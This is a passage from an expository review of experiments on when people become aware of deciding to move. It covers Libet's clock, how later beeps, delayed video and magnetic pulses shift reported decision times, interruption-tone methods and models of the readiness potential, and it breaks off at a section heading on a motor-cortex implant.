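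There is also evidence that reported decision times vary with when people actually decide. Kang and colleagues showed people a cloud of moving dots and asked which way it was drifting overall, and then when they had become aware of deciding. People gave earlier times when the direction was easier to see, as they should if deciding takes longer with weak evidence. The reported times could still be wrong, since someone who dated every decision 200 milliseconds too late would produce the same pattern.

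### A delay that people miss

People can also be quite wrong about the timing of their own mental work without noticing. The clearest case comes from experiments in which two tasks overlap. When a second stimulus closely follows a first and each needs its own response, the second response is slow. The usual explanation is that people can choose only one response at a time, so the second task has to wait.

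Suppose, using invented numbers, that a participant needs 100 milliseconds to perceive a stimulus, 200 to choose a response and 100 to make it, or 400 in all. The second stimulus arrives 100 milliseconds after the first. She has perceived it by 200 milliseconds on the experimenter's clock, but she is busy choosing her first response until 300. She therefore starts choosing her second response 100 milliseconds late, and that response takes 500 milliseconds instead of 400.

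Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on introspection*, asked people after every trial to estimate how long they had taken. When there was only one task, the estimates closely followed the real response times and varied with the same changes in difficulty. When there were two tasks, the delay in the second response was "totally absent" from the estimates. For example, a participant would take 500 milliseconds and report about 400.

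In *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, Marti, Sackur and colleagues (2010) collected four estimates on each trial, covering when participants perceived the stimuli, decided and responded. They used these to reconstruct how participants experienced an average trial. Estimates of decision time again correlated highly with objective measures, but participants did not notice the delay when the second stimulus had appeared and they were still occupied with the first. Marti and colleagues infer that participants became conscious of the second stimulus only once the first task had freed the resources that awareness requires. If so, participants correctly reported an experience that had started late.

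Other researchers have since found the same unawareness of the delay several times, though not with every combination of tasks. In one experiment, people missed the delay when a sound came before a visual stimulus, but noticed it when the order was reversed. This makes it less likely that a single bottleneck explains all the results.

The woman watching Libet's clock also has to do two things: form an intention to move and note where the spot is. If she can't note the position until she has finished deciding, she will pick up a later position than the right one without feeling that she was slow, and W will be too late. This is only an analogy, because she chooses when to move and is under no time pressure. But testing her with touches could not reveal such an error, since she makes no decision while waiting for a touch.

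### Whether the calibration carries over

Libet's gap would disappear only if people dated their intentions about 340 milliseconds too late, which is eight divisions on his dial. Most average errors on outside events are well below 100 milliseconds, and the largest late error above, Wolpe and colleagues' +95 milliseconds, is a little over two divisions. The largest error in either direction, −166 milliseconds, is early, so correcting for it would widen the gap. If people date intentions about as well as they date sounds and touches, the readiness potential starts before W.

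The error people make in timing a touch may not match the error they make in timing an intention. An intention may not start as sharply as a touch, and only participants timing an intention are doing something else when they have to read the clock. Even for external events, the error varies by sense, and changing the clock can shift the reported times of touches without shifting those of tones.

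## Changing the reported moment after the movement is over

If a participant notes where the clock hand is when she notices that she wants to move, nothing that happens after the movement should change W, the time she reports. To test this, an experimenter can change something just after she presses a button at will and see whether her report shifts. A shift would mean that later events affect the answer, as they would if people inferred the time of their intention afterwards.

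Comparing two conditions also removes some errors in reading the clock. A participant who always reads the hand 50 milliseconds late will do so in both conditions, so this error can't produce a difference between them. The test works best if she can't tell which condition is coming. If she expects the change, she may watch the clock differently before she presses, and the shift in her reported time would then have a cause that came before the movement.

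### Late beeps and a delayed view of the hand

William Banks and Eve Isham ran two such tests in *We infer rather than perceive the moment we decided to act* (2009). In the first, participants watched a clock like Libet's and pressed a button whenever they liked during its second turn. A beep that seemed to mark the press came 5 to 60 milliseconds after it. Participants then reported when they had decided to press.

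Participants placed the decision later when the beep came later. In *Do We Really Know What We Are Doing?* (2010), their chapter in Sinnott-Armstrong and Nadel's *Conscious Will and Responsibility* (2011), Banks and Isham report that W, the reported time of the decision, moved 0.77 milliseconds later for each extra millisecond of delay, or about 42 milliseconds between the shortest delay and the longest. W would not have shifted if people had ignored the beep, and would have shifted by one millisecond per millisecond if they had taken the beep as the time of the press and counted back a fixed interval from it. The statistics in the chapter imply that only eight people took part.

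Banks and Isham also recorded muscle activity, which began about 100 milliseconds before the button registered the press. According to the 2009 abstract, W came after the muscle activity began for every delay except the shortest. The chapter mentions this only for the delays of 40 and 60 milliseconds. By either account, the decisions people reported came too late to have started the movement.

A late W, the reported time of the decision, doesn't by itself show that the decision came late, because someone could have decided before moving and misread the clock. Banks and Isham reply that the timing of an earlier decision couldn't have depended on a beep that hadn't yet sounded. The shift in W with the beep shows that the beep affected the report, but an earlier decision could have affected it too.

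In the second test, participants saw their own hand on video, either without a delay or 120 milliseconds late. The decision times they reported were 44 milliseconds later when the video was delayed. This result matters because people often see their finger move, whereas they don't normally hear a beep that could mislead them.

Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar, in *Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions*, used a much longer delay and larger groups. One group of 56 students reported when they pressed a key, and another group of 49 reported when they decided to press it. Each student did 40 trials with an immediate tone and 40 with a tone delayed by half a second, in mixed order, and then 20 with no tone. The table gives the average reported times in milliseconds relative to the actual keypress.

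| Tone | Reported keypress | Reported decision |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | −11 | −11 |
| 500 ms late | +81 | +28 |
| None | −8 | −24 |

With the late tone, people on average placed their decision 28 milliseconds after they had carried it out. This effect shrank with practice, and by the last block of trials they placed the decision at about the time of the press. Reports on trials with an immediate tone also became earlier during the session, until students were dating their keypresses too early. Matute and colleagues suggest that the students learned to subtract some time from the tone, and then did so on the immediate trials as well. This makes more sense if they were estimating when they decided than if they were reading the time directly from experience.

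Later events can shift W, but the size of the shift varied widely between experiments. The half-second tone moved the reported time of decisions by 39 milliseconds, or 0.08 milliseconds for each millisecond of delay, about a tenth of the 0.77 found in the original beep experiment. When 38 people later did a similar task with beeps 5 and 60 milliseconds after the press, the reported times of their decisions and presses shifted by only about 7 milliseconds on average between the two delays, a rate of 0.13. Telling some of them about the delay halfway through made no clear difference. The effect on W is probably real, but the rate of 0.77 comes from eight people and is likely to be too high for people in general.

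### Weighing several cues

People often have more than one clue to when something happened, and each clue is imprecise. They can usually estimate the time better by averaging the clues than by relying on one, provided that they give more weight to the reliable ones. If cue *i* suggests the time *tᵢ*, and repeated estimates from that cue alone would scatter with a standard deviation of *σᵢ*, then the most precise weighted average is

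estimate = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

The weights add up to one. The formula assumes that the errors in the cues are independent and that all the cues concern the same event.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant has a vague sense of having wanted to move 250 milliseconds before the press, with a scatter of 120 milliseconds. She also has a sense of when she pressed. Counting back from the press suggests a decision at −100, with a scatter of 60. The estimate from the press scatters half as much, so it gets four times the weight:

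0.2 × (−250) + 0.8 × (−100) = −130

Now the experimenter makes the press seem 50 milliseconds later than it was. Counting back gives −50 instead of −100, and the average becomes −90. W shifts by 40 milliseconds, which is the delay multiplied by the weight of the delayed cue. Dividing the shift by the delay therefore gives an estimate of the weight.

The combined estimate in this example scatters by about 54 milliseconds, less than either cue does alone. Inference could therefore make W more consistent but less accurate, so the small standard errors in Libet's data are no evidence that his students weren't inferring W.

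For Banks and Isham's video, the weight is

44 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.37

That leaves 0.63 for everything that the video did not delay. The participant could still feel her finger move and touch the button, and she may have heard the button click. Her brain may also have kept some record of the command it sent to the muscles. She may also have had a real memory of where the clock hand was when she wanted to move, but the experiment doesn't show whether that memory accounts for none of the 0.63, nearly all of it, or something in between.

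The beep had a weight of 0.77 in the other experiment. The two weights can add up to more than 1 (they total 1.14) because the cues were not competing for shares of a single estimate. When a beep seems to signal the press, people may give it much of the weight they would otherwise give to seeing or feeling the press.

Banks and Isham argue in their chapter that a rate of 0.77 rather than 1 is no evidence that a fixed, earlier moment of decision also contributed to W. They reason that adding a constant to a time taken from the beep would shift W by the same amount at every delay, leaving the rate at 1. But people might average the two times instead. If they gave the beep a weight of 0.77 and a fixed memory of the earlier moment a weight of 0.23, the rate would be 0.77. Banks and Isham's own explanation, that people got used to the late beeps and came to hear them as closer to the press, also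 fits this rate.

According to the 2009 abstract, a brain event before the response could have "at most, a small influence" on the report. That is a fair conclusion from the beep experiment, where only 0.23 is left over, but the video experiment allows for a much larger influence. An experimenter could narrow the range by delaying the sight and sound of the movement together. The feel of the movement would still be a problem, since it travels along the participant's own nerves.

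A fixed weight can't be the whole explanation. At a rate of 0.77, Matute's tone, which came half a second after the press, would have moved the reported time of decisions by 385 milliseconds, not 39. People presumably stop treating a sound as a sign of the press when it comes too long afterwards.

### Whether people work back from the movement they report

In the simplest form of retrospective inference, people would decide when they moved and subtract a short interval. W would then depend entirely on M, the reported time of the movement, and anything that shifted one should shift the other by the same amount.

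In Banks and Isham's chapter, each millisecond of delay in the beep moved M by only 0.35 milliseconds, while W moved by 0.77 with the same button. They take this to mean that people don't infer W from M alone. Matute's students showed the opposite pattern, since the late tone moved their reported keypresses by 92 milliseconds and their reported decisions by 39. Both comparisons count against the idea that people get W by subtracting a fixed amount from M, though the second is between different groups of people. Neither shows which report is generally easier to shift.

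Banks and Isham's number displays give another reason to doubt that people arrive at W, the reported decision time, by subtracting a fixed amount from M, the reported time of the press. When the numbers appeared in random order instead of the usual one, W was about 350 milliseconds earlier, but M was only 40 milliseconds earlier (20 milliseconds too late instead of 60). If people subtracted a fixed amount, W would also have moved by only 40 milliseconds. However, the statistics imply that only five people reported decision times.

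Other evidence does tie W to M. In 2017, Dominik and colleagues found that participants who began with W reports gave about the same times for deciding and moving, a result also reported in the poster *Consciously perceived timing of "the first urge to move" does not relate*. Participants who had first done a session of M reports gave earlier times for W, as Libet's students had.

One explanation is that people do not experience the decision separately from the movement. When asked about the movement and then about the decision, they realise that the answers should differ, so they place the decision a little earlier. Another is that the instructions are unclear at first. Newcomers may take "when you decided to press" to mean nearly the same as "when you pressed", and practice with M may teach them the difference. In that case, the later sessions give better measurements.

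*(Non)-experiencing the intention to move* favours training as the explanation, since prior experience with M made W earlier even though newcomers could already tell the two apart. The results from Matute's groups are closer to Dominik's. Each student reported only decisions or only keypresses, and without tones the two averages were just 16 milliseconds apart, with a standard error of about 11. In the beep experiment with 38 people, task order made no measurable difference, perhaps because the beep gave everyone the same reference point. The order effect is real in some experiments, but it can't by itself show that people have no sense of when they decided.

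Banks and Isham also asked people to time a decision they had not made themselves. Viewers watched a film of a hand doing the task in front of a Libet clock and reported when the person in the film had decided to press. Two viewers objected that they had no way of knowing, but went ahead after the experimenters told them that "subtle cues" would reveal the moment. With no beep in the film, viewers placed the decision an average of 220 milliseconds before the press. When there was a beep, each additional millisecond of its delay moved their estimates by 0.48 milliseconds.

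The 220 milliseconds figure is close to what Libet's students reported about themselves. People evidently have some idea of how long before a movement a decision ought to come, and can use it to produce a believable W without access to the intention. That doesn't prove that they do so for their own movements, where they may still observe the intention directly. Banks and Isham accept that the test is one-sided. Very different answers about strangers would have counted against their theory, but similar answers fit several theories, including the idea that viewers imagine making the movement themselves.

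### A magnetic pulse after the press

In *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution* (2007), Hakwan Lau, Robert Rogers and Richard Passingham disturbed the brain directly instead of giving people misleading information through beeps or videos. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that alters activity in the brain tissue beneath it. They aimed the pulse at the pre-supplementary motor area, a region in the middle of the frontal lobe that becomes more active when people attend to their intentions.

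The pulse came either immediately after a spontaneous movement or 200 milliseconds later. It moved W earlier and M later, and the size of these shifts was similar at both pulse times. Three control experiments indicated that the effect was limited to a certain time window, one modality and the site of stimulation. A general disturbance should have had broader effects, so it is unlikely that the pulse merely startled people or made them worse at using the clock. Lau and his colleagues concluded that the perceived onset of an intention depends at least partly on brain activity after the action.

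The direction of the shifts is harder to explain. *Action fluency and conscious intention* points out that if later events bias W, they should draw it towards the action, since the action comes after the intention. The beeps and the video did this, but the magnetic pulse pushed W away from the movement. The pulse also moved W and M in opposite directions, whereas the two would have shifted together if people had worked out W by counting back a fixed interval from M.

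Lau and his colleagues propose a model in which people estimate these times by combining noisy cues. In a general version of their model, the pulse might make a signal in the brain noisier, so that people give it less weight and their estimate moves towards the time suggested by the other cues. M could move later if people relied less on the command to move and more on the feel of the button, which comes afterwards. W could move earlier if people relied less on a weak signal near the movement and more on their belief that wanting comes well before moving. But a similar explanation would fit shifts in the opposite directions. A proper test of the model would require knowing beforehand what time each cue suggests and how reliable it is.

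An earlier brain-imaging study by the same group suggests that people do use a signal from before the movement. Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2006), in *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions*, asked 15 people to press a button at will. In some blocks they reported when they had pressed it, and in others they only had to remember where a dot appeared when they pressed. Having to report the time increased activity in the cingulate motor area, a region that sends signals to the motor cortex and spinal cord. On average, participants placed the press 35 milliseconds before it happened, and those with larger increases in activity tended to give earlier times (a correlation of −0.57).

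The group then reanalyzed a 2004 experiment in which people had reported when they first felt the intention to move. There, too, people with a larger increase in activity in the pre-supplementary motor area gave earlier times, with a correlation of −0.58. Lau and colleagues suggest that attending to an intention strengthens the activity that builds up before a movement, so it reaches the level needed for a report sooner. They extended the line through the data to the point where attention would cause no increase, and W there was −120 milliseconds instead of the −228 that people reported. On this view, asking people to look out for an intention makes it seem to begin about a tenth of a second earlier.

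The figure of −120 is quite speculative. It comes from a line fitted across different people, and raising activity in any one of them might not move that person's W. Participants in the comparison condition for intentions were also reporting when they moved, so zero on the scale does not mean paying no attention. Brain imaging of this kind follows changes in blood flow over several seconds, and the scanner in the 2006 study took one image of the whole brain every three seconds. A method this slow can't cleanly separate activity 200 milliseconds before a press from activity 200 milliseconds after it, although Lau's team thought that the activity in the cingulate motor area peaked early enough to reflect preparation. The magnetic pulses suggest that activity after the press matters too.

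### Numb hands

If people infer the time of an intention partly from the feel of moving, making that feeling less clear might change W. Shum and colleagues tested 78 people, who put a hand and forearm in water for 20 seconds before each block of 20 trials. In two conditions the water was at 10°C, and participants cooled either the right hand, which would press the key, or the left. In a third condition, they put the right hand in water at a comfortable 30°C.

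W averaged −76 milliseconds after cooling the right hand, −67 after cooling the left and −77 after warm water. The data were about 17 times as likely if the condition made no difference as if it did. Splitting the blocks in half gave no sign of an effect that faded as the hand warmed up. The experiment was much larger than Banks and Isham's, and the team had registered its plan in advance, so the null result should be taken seriously.

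But Shum and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether signals from the body help bring about the decision to press, not whether people infer W. They cooled the hand before the task and altered nothing after the press. They also acknowledge that the cold may not have numbed the hand enough, or that pain may have cancelled the effect of numbness.

People who were inferring W might show no effect for another reason. Cold water may make the feel of the keypress less reliable, which would reduce its weight, but it does not make the press feel 100 milliseconds late. If the sight, sound and feel of the press all indicate nearly the same time, shifting weight from one to another barely changes the average. The weights matter when the cues disagree, as they did when the beep or the video was late.

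The null result counts against the idea that W depends mainly on sensations from the hand. An experiment in Banks and Isham's chapter gives similar evidence for M. They compared three buttons. The softest was almost too soft to feel, and the stiffest took 26.7 newtons to close, roughly the weight of a 2.7-kilogram object. People dated the press somewhat earlier with the stiffest button, but the differences were not statistically reliable. Obhi, whom the chapter cites, did find a difference when people pressed the same button gently or hard. Their average M was −136 milliseconds for gentle presses and −81 milliseconds for forceful ones, though pressing hard on purpose also changes how people prepare the movement.

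### Suggesting an answer

*When the Clock Lies*, a preprint, tested whether an authority could influence W. In an online version of the task, 240 people pressed a button at will. A stationary clock hand then appeared, and they said whether they had decided before that time, after it or "right now", meaning at that time. The experimenters told one group that the hand showed an AI system's prediction of their decision, and the other that its position was random. People in the first group chose "right now" more often. The effect was strongest when the hand was 75 milliseconds later than the researchers' estimate of the participant's W.

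These people saw the same kind of display after the same kind of movement, and only their beliefs about the display differed. The result can be explained without assuming that anyone's experience or memory of deciding changed. Even among Libet's trained students, single reports of intention varied by more than 75 milliseconds, so a person may be unable to tell whether a time that far away is wrong. If a supposedly expert system proposes that time, it is sensible to agree. The experiment shows how much suggestion can influence people's reports when they are uncertain, but people can be uncertain about when something happened even if it happened at a definite time.

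### How much of W people infer

The strongest claim is that people infer W entirely, without any trace of an earlier decision. This fits the findings that viewers easily dated a stranger's decision and that some newcomers give the same time for deciding and moving. It fits less well with the size of the shifts, because W moved by less than the delay in every experiment, and usually by much less. Undelayed cues from the movement could explain this in the video experiment, so the small shifts don't refute the claim, but it goes further than the evidence. Some newcomers also separate W from M, which suggests that they base W on something besides the movement.

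Partial inference explains more of the results. It allows a beep to shift W part of the way, by an amount that depends on how believable the beep is. It is also compatible with Haggard's (2005) view in *Conscious intention and motor cognition* that the experience of intending comes from preparation for action in the frontal and parietal areas of the brain, and "not merely from retrospective inference". However, partial inference can accommodate almost any size of effect until someone measures the reliability of each cue separately.

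A third possibility is that the beep alters only the memory of W. The participant becomes aware of her intention at a definite time and notes the clock correctly, but a later event changes the position she remembers. The experiments can't rule this out, because participants always answered after the beep, the video or the pulse could have affected their memory. They also can't rule out that the experience of deciding takes a few hundred milliseconds to form, and that later events change it before it is complete. The choice between these two explanations comes up again with illusions of colour and motion. Asking people how sure they are doesn't seem to help. In the experiment with 38 participants, people were as confident after a late beep as after an early one, although the late beep had moved their answers.

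Partial inference and altered memory can both be true, since people may combine a real but distorted memory with a guess from the movement. For the accuracy of W, the more useful question is how far the guess could have moved the average from the time of awareness. Let *k* be the weight of the guess, X the time it suggests and A the true time of awareness. If there are no other errors, then

W = (1 − k)A + kX

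A = (W − kX) ÷ (1 − k)

In Libet's main series of spontaneous movements, W averaged −192 milliseconds and the readiness potential began at about −535 milliseconds. The table shows when awareness would have occurred for three of the weights above. One column assumes people guess that they decided at the moment they moved, and the other assumes they guess 220 milliseconds before the movement, as viewers did for the stranger's hand.

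| Weight of the guess | Awareness if the guess is 0 ms | Awareness if the guess is −220 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (beeps, 38 people) | −221 | −188 |
| 0.37 (delayed video) | −305 | −176 |
| 0.77 (beeps, 8 people) | −835 | −98 |

These weights may not apply to Libet's students, who heard no beeps, and the weight of one delayed cue may be only part of the total weight of inference. If the weight is small, W stays close to the time of awareness whatever people guess, and the readiness potential still comes before awareness. But with a weight of 0.77, the same W is compatible with awareness 300 milliseconds before the readiness potential or more than 400 milliseconds after it.

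## Checking the clock against interruptions and brain recordings

Events after a movement can shift W, the reported time of the intention. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking about the intention before the person moves, when they can't yet infer its timing from the movement. Another option is to look for brain activity that occurs earlier on trials with an earlier W.

### Random tones and cancelled movements

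Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008), in *The timing of the conscious intention to move*, estimated when intentions began without asking participants to report the time. Participants moved a finger whenever they liked while tones sounded at random. If they were already preparing to move when a tone came, they had to cancel the movement; otherwise, they had to ignore the tone and carry on.

The experimenters base the estimate on when tones sounded in the seconds before each movement that people actually made. If people ignored all the tones, a tone would be as likely to fall two seconds before a movement as one second before. But when a tone makes someone cancel a movement, neither the movement nor the tone is counted. Tones are therefore scarce in the period when people already know they are about to move, and become common again just before the movement, when it is too late to stop. *The Berlin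 Brain-Computer Interface*, an overview of one group's work, puts this point of no return about 200 milliseconds before the movement.

Suppose, for example, that the intention always begins 1,400 milliseconds before the planned movement:

| Tone before planned movement | What the participant does | Tone in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,400 ms | Ignores it and moves later | Yes |
| 1,400 to 200 ms | Cancels the movement | No |
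| Less than 200 ms | Moves, because she can't stop | Yes |

A graph of the recorded tones then has a dip, and its early edge gives the onset of the intention, which Matsuhashi and Hallett called T. In real data the edge slopes, because the onset varies from one movement to the next. At each distance from the movement,

tones found ÷ tones expected = 1 − share of movements cancelled

If half the expected tones are missing 1,400 milliseconds before movement, people cancelled half the movements they would otherwise have made 1,400 milliseconds after a tone. Choosing a different cutoff for the share of missing tones would give a different T from the same data.

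T averaged about 1.4 seconds before the movement, roughly seven times as early as Libet's W. Some researchers think results like this overturn Libet's order because they put the intention so close to the start of the readiness potential, but Matsuhashi and Hallett did not draw that conclusion. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, gave the same people both tasks. The tones again gave an earlier onset than the clock, so differences between participants in separate studies can't explain the gap.

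### What the tones may do to the intention

The method assumes that people can judge instantly whether they are preparing to move. Any delay makes T too early, because people will cancel if an intention begins while they are still checking, even though it wasn't there when the tone sounded. But this delay explains only part of the gap between the methods, because the judgement would have to take 1.2 seconds to bring T from −1,400 milliseconds to Libet's −200.

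The method also assumes that making the judgement doesn't disturb the preparation. If tones distracted people and made them put off moving for a second, few movements would occur in the second after a tone, and the record would show a dip even if nobody had cancelled an intended movement. Telling people to ignore every tone would show how much of the dip comes from distraction. Tones that startled people into moving would partly fill the dip.

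Even if both assumptions hold, the tone may prompt the awareness that the experimenter wants to detect. Matsuhashi and Hallett allowed for this by proposing two thresholds, as *Action fluency and conscious intention* explains. Once preparation passes the lower one, people can notice it if something draws their attention to it. They notice it unprompted only when it passes the higher one. Similarly, if someone asks whether your shoes feel tight, you can answer immediately, even if you weren't aware of your shoes a moment earlier. Verbaarschot and her colleagues think the two tasks time different phases of one intention, one when people could report it if asked and a second when they could report it unprompted.

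On this view, T and W could both be accurate. But T would then be the earliest time at which people could become aware of an intention if something interrupted them, which usually doesn't happen.

The tone might even create the intention. When a participant with a faint inclination to move hears the tone, she has to decide whether that inclination counts as preparing. Asking herself this may turn it into a definite intention. An early T would then show how early a question can prompt an intention, and W would remain the only estimate of when one appears without a question.

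### Whether the answers follow the readiness potential

If people's answers reflect how far their preparation has progressed, brain recordings from just before the interruption should differ according to the answer. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues reported in 2019 that a slow drift like the readiness potential came before interruptions at which people indicated that they were already preparing to move, but not before the others.

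However, participants in that study answered "yes" by making the movement at once. *Probing for intentions* points out that some of them may have been too close to moving to stop. Those trials would show a strong readiness potential whether or not the person was aware of preparing.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz designed the experiment in *Probing for intentions* to separate these cases. On each trial, people waited about three seconds and then pressed the spacebar whenever they liked. If a tone sounded first, they had to hold back, and a press within 200 milliseconds of the tone counted as a failure to stop. One second after the tone, they were asked whether they had been preparing to move when they heard it. On average, participants failed to stop after 24 per cent of tones, answered "yes" after 27 per cent, "no" after 40 per cent and "unsure" after 9 per cent.

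The main analysis covered 20 people, after the team left out four with no visible readiness potential. A drift like the readiness potential came before the failures, but the voltage was no different before "yes" answers than before "no" answers. The data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. (The published p-value for this comparison, 0.004, looks like a misprint, since it doesn't fit the test statistic beside it.) When the team counted the failures as "yes" answers, a drift appeared before "yes" answers, as in the 2019 study.

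This is good evidence that late trials can produce a false link, although one comparison was inconclusive. The voltage before failures did not differ reliably from the voltage before "yes" answers, and only the slopes differed. Each person gave only about 20 "yes" answers on average, which is few for such a noisy signal.

Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues then revised their own task so that people answered with the other hand, and in 2023 they too found no difference in the readiness potential. In a second experiment, people rated how ready they had been to move from 0 to 7, and the ratings did not vary with the readiness potential either.

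They did follow beta power, the strength of brain rhythms at roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second. Beta power over the motor cortex falls as people prepare to move, and Gavenas's team also found less power in the lower part of the beta range before "yes" answers. Their p-value was 0.004, but the corresponding Bayes factor was 0.71, which slightly favours no difference, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value alone implies.

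In Gavenas's experiment, people said "yes" more often when the tone came later in the trial, which the team took as a sign that people could do the task. But someone who knows she usually presses after about four seconds could also reason that, four seconds in, she must have been about to press. Interrupting people before they move stops them from inferring the intention from the movement, but they can still infer it from the time that has passed.

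### Interrupting people as they type

The typing experiments in *Action fluency and conscious intention* used more purposeful actions. People had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. When interrupted, those who said they had been about to type also had to name the word. The first experiment's estimate was 1,081 milliseconds before the word (95 per cent confidence interval 395 to 1,766), and the second's was 1,295 milliseconds (771 to 1,819).

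These times are relative to a word that the person never got to type. The researchers used her usual pace, which slowed over the minute, to predict when she would have started typing it. Being about to type a word may also mean something different from being about to move. A participant who has just thought of "giraffe" can truthfully say she was about to type it, even if she has not yet begun to prepare the finger movements. An onset more than a second before the predicted start might therefore mark when she thought of the word.

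In the second experiment, the researchers also recorded brain activity from 26 people and found a stronger drift before "yes" answers than before "no" answers. They had excluded interruptions where people carried on typing, so this difference is less likely than the one in the 2019 study to come from trials where it was too late to stop. But the interruptions that led to a "yes" came about 1,100 milliseconds before the expected word, compared with 1,435 for a "no". The readiness potential grows as an action approaches, so the difference might appear even if people's answers didn't depend on the potential.

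Touch-typists use a fixed hand for each letter, so the researchers could also look for signs that the brain was preparing to move that hand. In the second before a "yes" interruption, activity on the two sides of the head had, on average, already begun to differ according to which hand would type the first letter. This suggests that the tone did not create the preparation, though it might still have created the awareness of it. The evidence is modest, with p = 0.03 in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and p = 0.08 when the researchers reanalysed 20 of the participants using a different reference for the electrodes.

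### What the readiness potential may be

W comes after the readiness potential, but what this implies depends on what the potential is. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* describes its discovery by Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke in 1964. They had people flex a finger at irregular intervals of 15 to 25 seconds, then aligned the brain recordings to the movements and averaged them. The average began to drift about 1.5 seconds before the movement. On the classical interpretation, the drift reflects preparation, in which a chain of brain events makes the motor cortex gradually more excitable until the movement occurs.

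In 2012, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed that the drift comes largely from averaging random fluctuations. In their model, brain activity *x* wanders up and down, and a movement starts when it happens to reach a threshold:

rate of change of *x* = *I* − *kx* + noise

*I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to do the task. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls the activity back down. *Probing for intentions* sets *I* to 0.11, *k* to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.298. Without noise, *x* would settle at 0.11 ÷ 0.5, or 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the person moves only when noise raises *x* the rest of the way.

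The noise has no trend, but averaging backwards from the movements produces one. Suppose someone averages a river's level over the week before each flood. The average will rise smoothly towards the flood, even if the rain came at random and no single week looked like that. The river also rose many other times without flooding, but the average leaves those out. In the same way, the readiness potential includes only the fluctuations that ended in a movement.

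If the potential is preparation, something begins in the brain about half a second before the movement in Libet's main series, and W is about 340 milliseconds late relative to that. If the potential comes from averaging fluctuations, no particular event happens when the curve leaves the baseline. The main event is then the crossing of the threshold shortly before the movement, and a W of −200 milliseconds could be close to that. In that case, the readiness potential would give us no reason to think that people become aware of their decisions late, but it wouldn't show that they date them correctly either. This model also makes T harder to interpret, because it contains no event that regularly happens one to two seconds before a movement.

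*Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time, and Waiting Time* (Schurger, 2018) uses an extension of the model in which the intention appears when activity crosses a level below the threshold for moving. W would then date that crossing. The paper reanalysed data from 14 people who had watched a clock that completed a circuit every three seconds. The model predicted that the shape of the potential would vary with both the reported decision time and how long people waited before pressing. Gavenas's team looked for a relationship between the shape and waiting time in their own data and did not find one.

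The fluctuation model is one alternative to preparation. Bogler and colleagues pointed out that activity climbing steadily, at a different speed on each trial, can also explain the shape of the potential and people's waiting times. Gavenas's team compared several models by simulating 10,000 trials of each. Most of the models, including the classical one, predicted a difference between "yes" and "no" answers that the recordings did not show.

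The best-fitting model combined random fluctuations with answers that depended on whether activity rose or fell in the 200 milliseconds after the tone. If this model is right, people use activity after the tone to answer a question about their state at the tone. But the recordings didn't show the difference that the model predicts after the tone, perhaps because the brain's response to the sound hid it. Answers based on a signal unrelated to the readiness potential would fit the results before the tone just as well, and Gavenas's team think it more likely that people rely at least partly on such a signal, possibly beta power.

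### Early and late reports

Libet compared the average times of brain activity and reported awareness, but one event can come before another on average even if the two are unrelated. *Lost in time* argues that claims about what causes an intention require comparing the times trial by trial. If a brain event causes the awareness that people report, it should come earlier on trials with an early W than on trials with a late one.

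Haggard and Eimer tested this in 1999 with eight people, who pressed a key with the left or right hand and reported when they had first begun to prepare the movement. In some blocks they chose which hand to use each time. That let the researchers measure the lateralised readiness potential, the extra activity over the side of the brain opposite the moving hand. Guggisberg and Mottaz consider it a more specific marker of movement preparation than the ordinary readiness potential.

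Each person's trials were split into the half with earlier reports and the half with later ones. W averaged −530 milliseconds in the early half and −179 in the late half. The lateralised readiness potential also began earlier in the early half, at −906 milliseconds on average instead of −713, but the ordinary readiness potential did not.

The result was fragile, because p was 0.036 in a one-tailed test and would have been about 0.07 in a two-tailed one. A second method of estimating the onset placed it 377 milliseconds later on average, which would move it from −906 to −529 milliseconds, almost exactly the W on those trials. Depending on the method, the same recordings could therefore place the onset over a third of a second before the reported intention or at about the same time.

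Schlegel and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger group in 2013 and found no such relationship within individuals, even for the lateralised potential. *Chasing the Rainbow* (2017) cites both studies as evidence that the readiness potential and the experience of intending are largely independent.

It would take a strong relationship to show up in data like these, because errors in either measurement weaken a correlation:

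observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of W × reliability of brain measure)

Reliability here means the share of a measure's variation that is real. Suppose the true correlation between W and the brain measure is 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.2. The observed correlation would be about 0.19, which a study of eight people would be unlikely to detect. Failing to find a correlation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

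Other experiments show that a readiness potential can occur when people report no intention. According to *Chasing the Rainbow*, a readiness potential precedes movements that people make under hypnotic suggestion and experience as involuntary. In *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action* (2026), people played a sliding-block game, and a negative drift began about 600 milliseconds before their moves. The drift was about as large whether or not people were aware of making the move. It was further back on the head than the usual readiness potential, so it may not be the same thing.

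### Single neurons

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal than electrodes on the scalp. In 2011, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman reported recordings from 12 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients pressed a key at will and used a clock to report when they had decided to. Many neurons in the frontal lobe gradually fired faster or slower as the reported time approached, starting up to 1.5 seconds before it. A computer analysing about 250 neurons in the supplementary motor area could detect an upcoming decision 700 milliseconds before the reported time, with over 80 per cent accuracy.

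This makes it hard to dismiss the early brain activity as a product of averaging scalp recordings, though random fluctuations could also produce gradual changes in single neurons. It is weaker evidence about W, because reported intentions usually come only a fraction of a second before the movement. Neurons that predict the movement will therefore predict W as well, even if people worked out W by counting back from the press. Hallett, writing about single-neuron recordings, noted that the time at which people can notice an upcoming movement "may depend on how we interrogate our brain".

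### A man with an implant in his motor cortex

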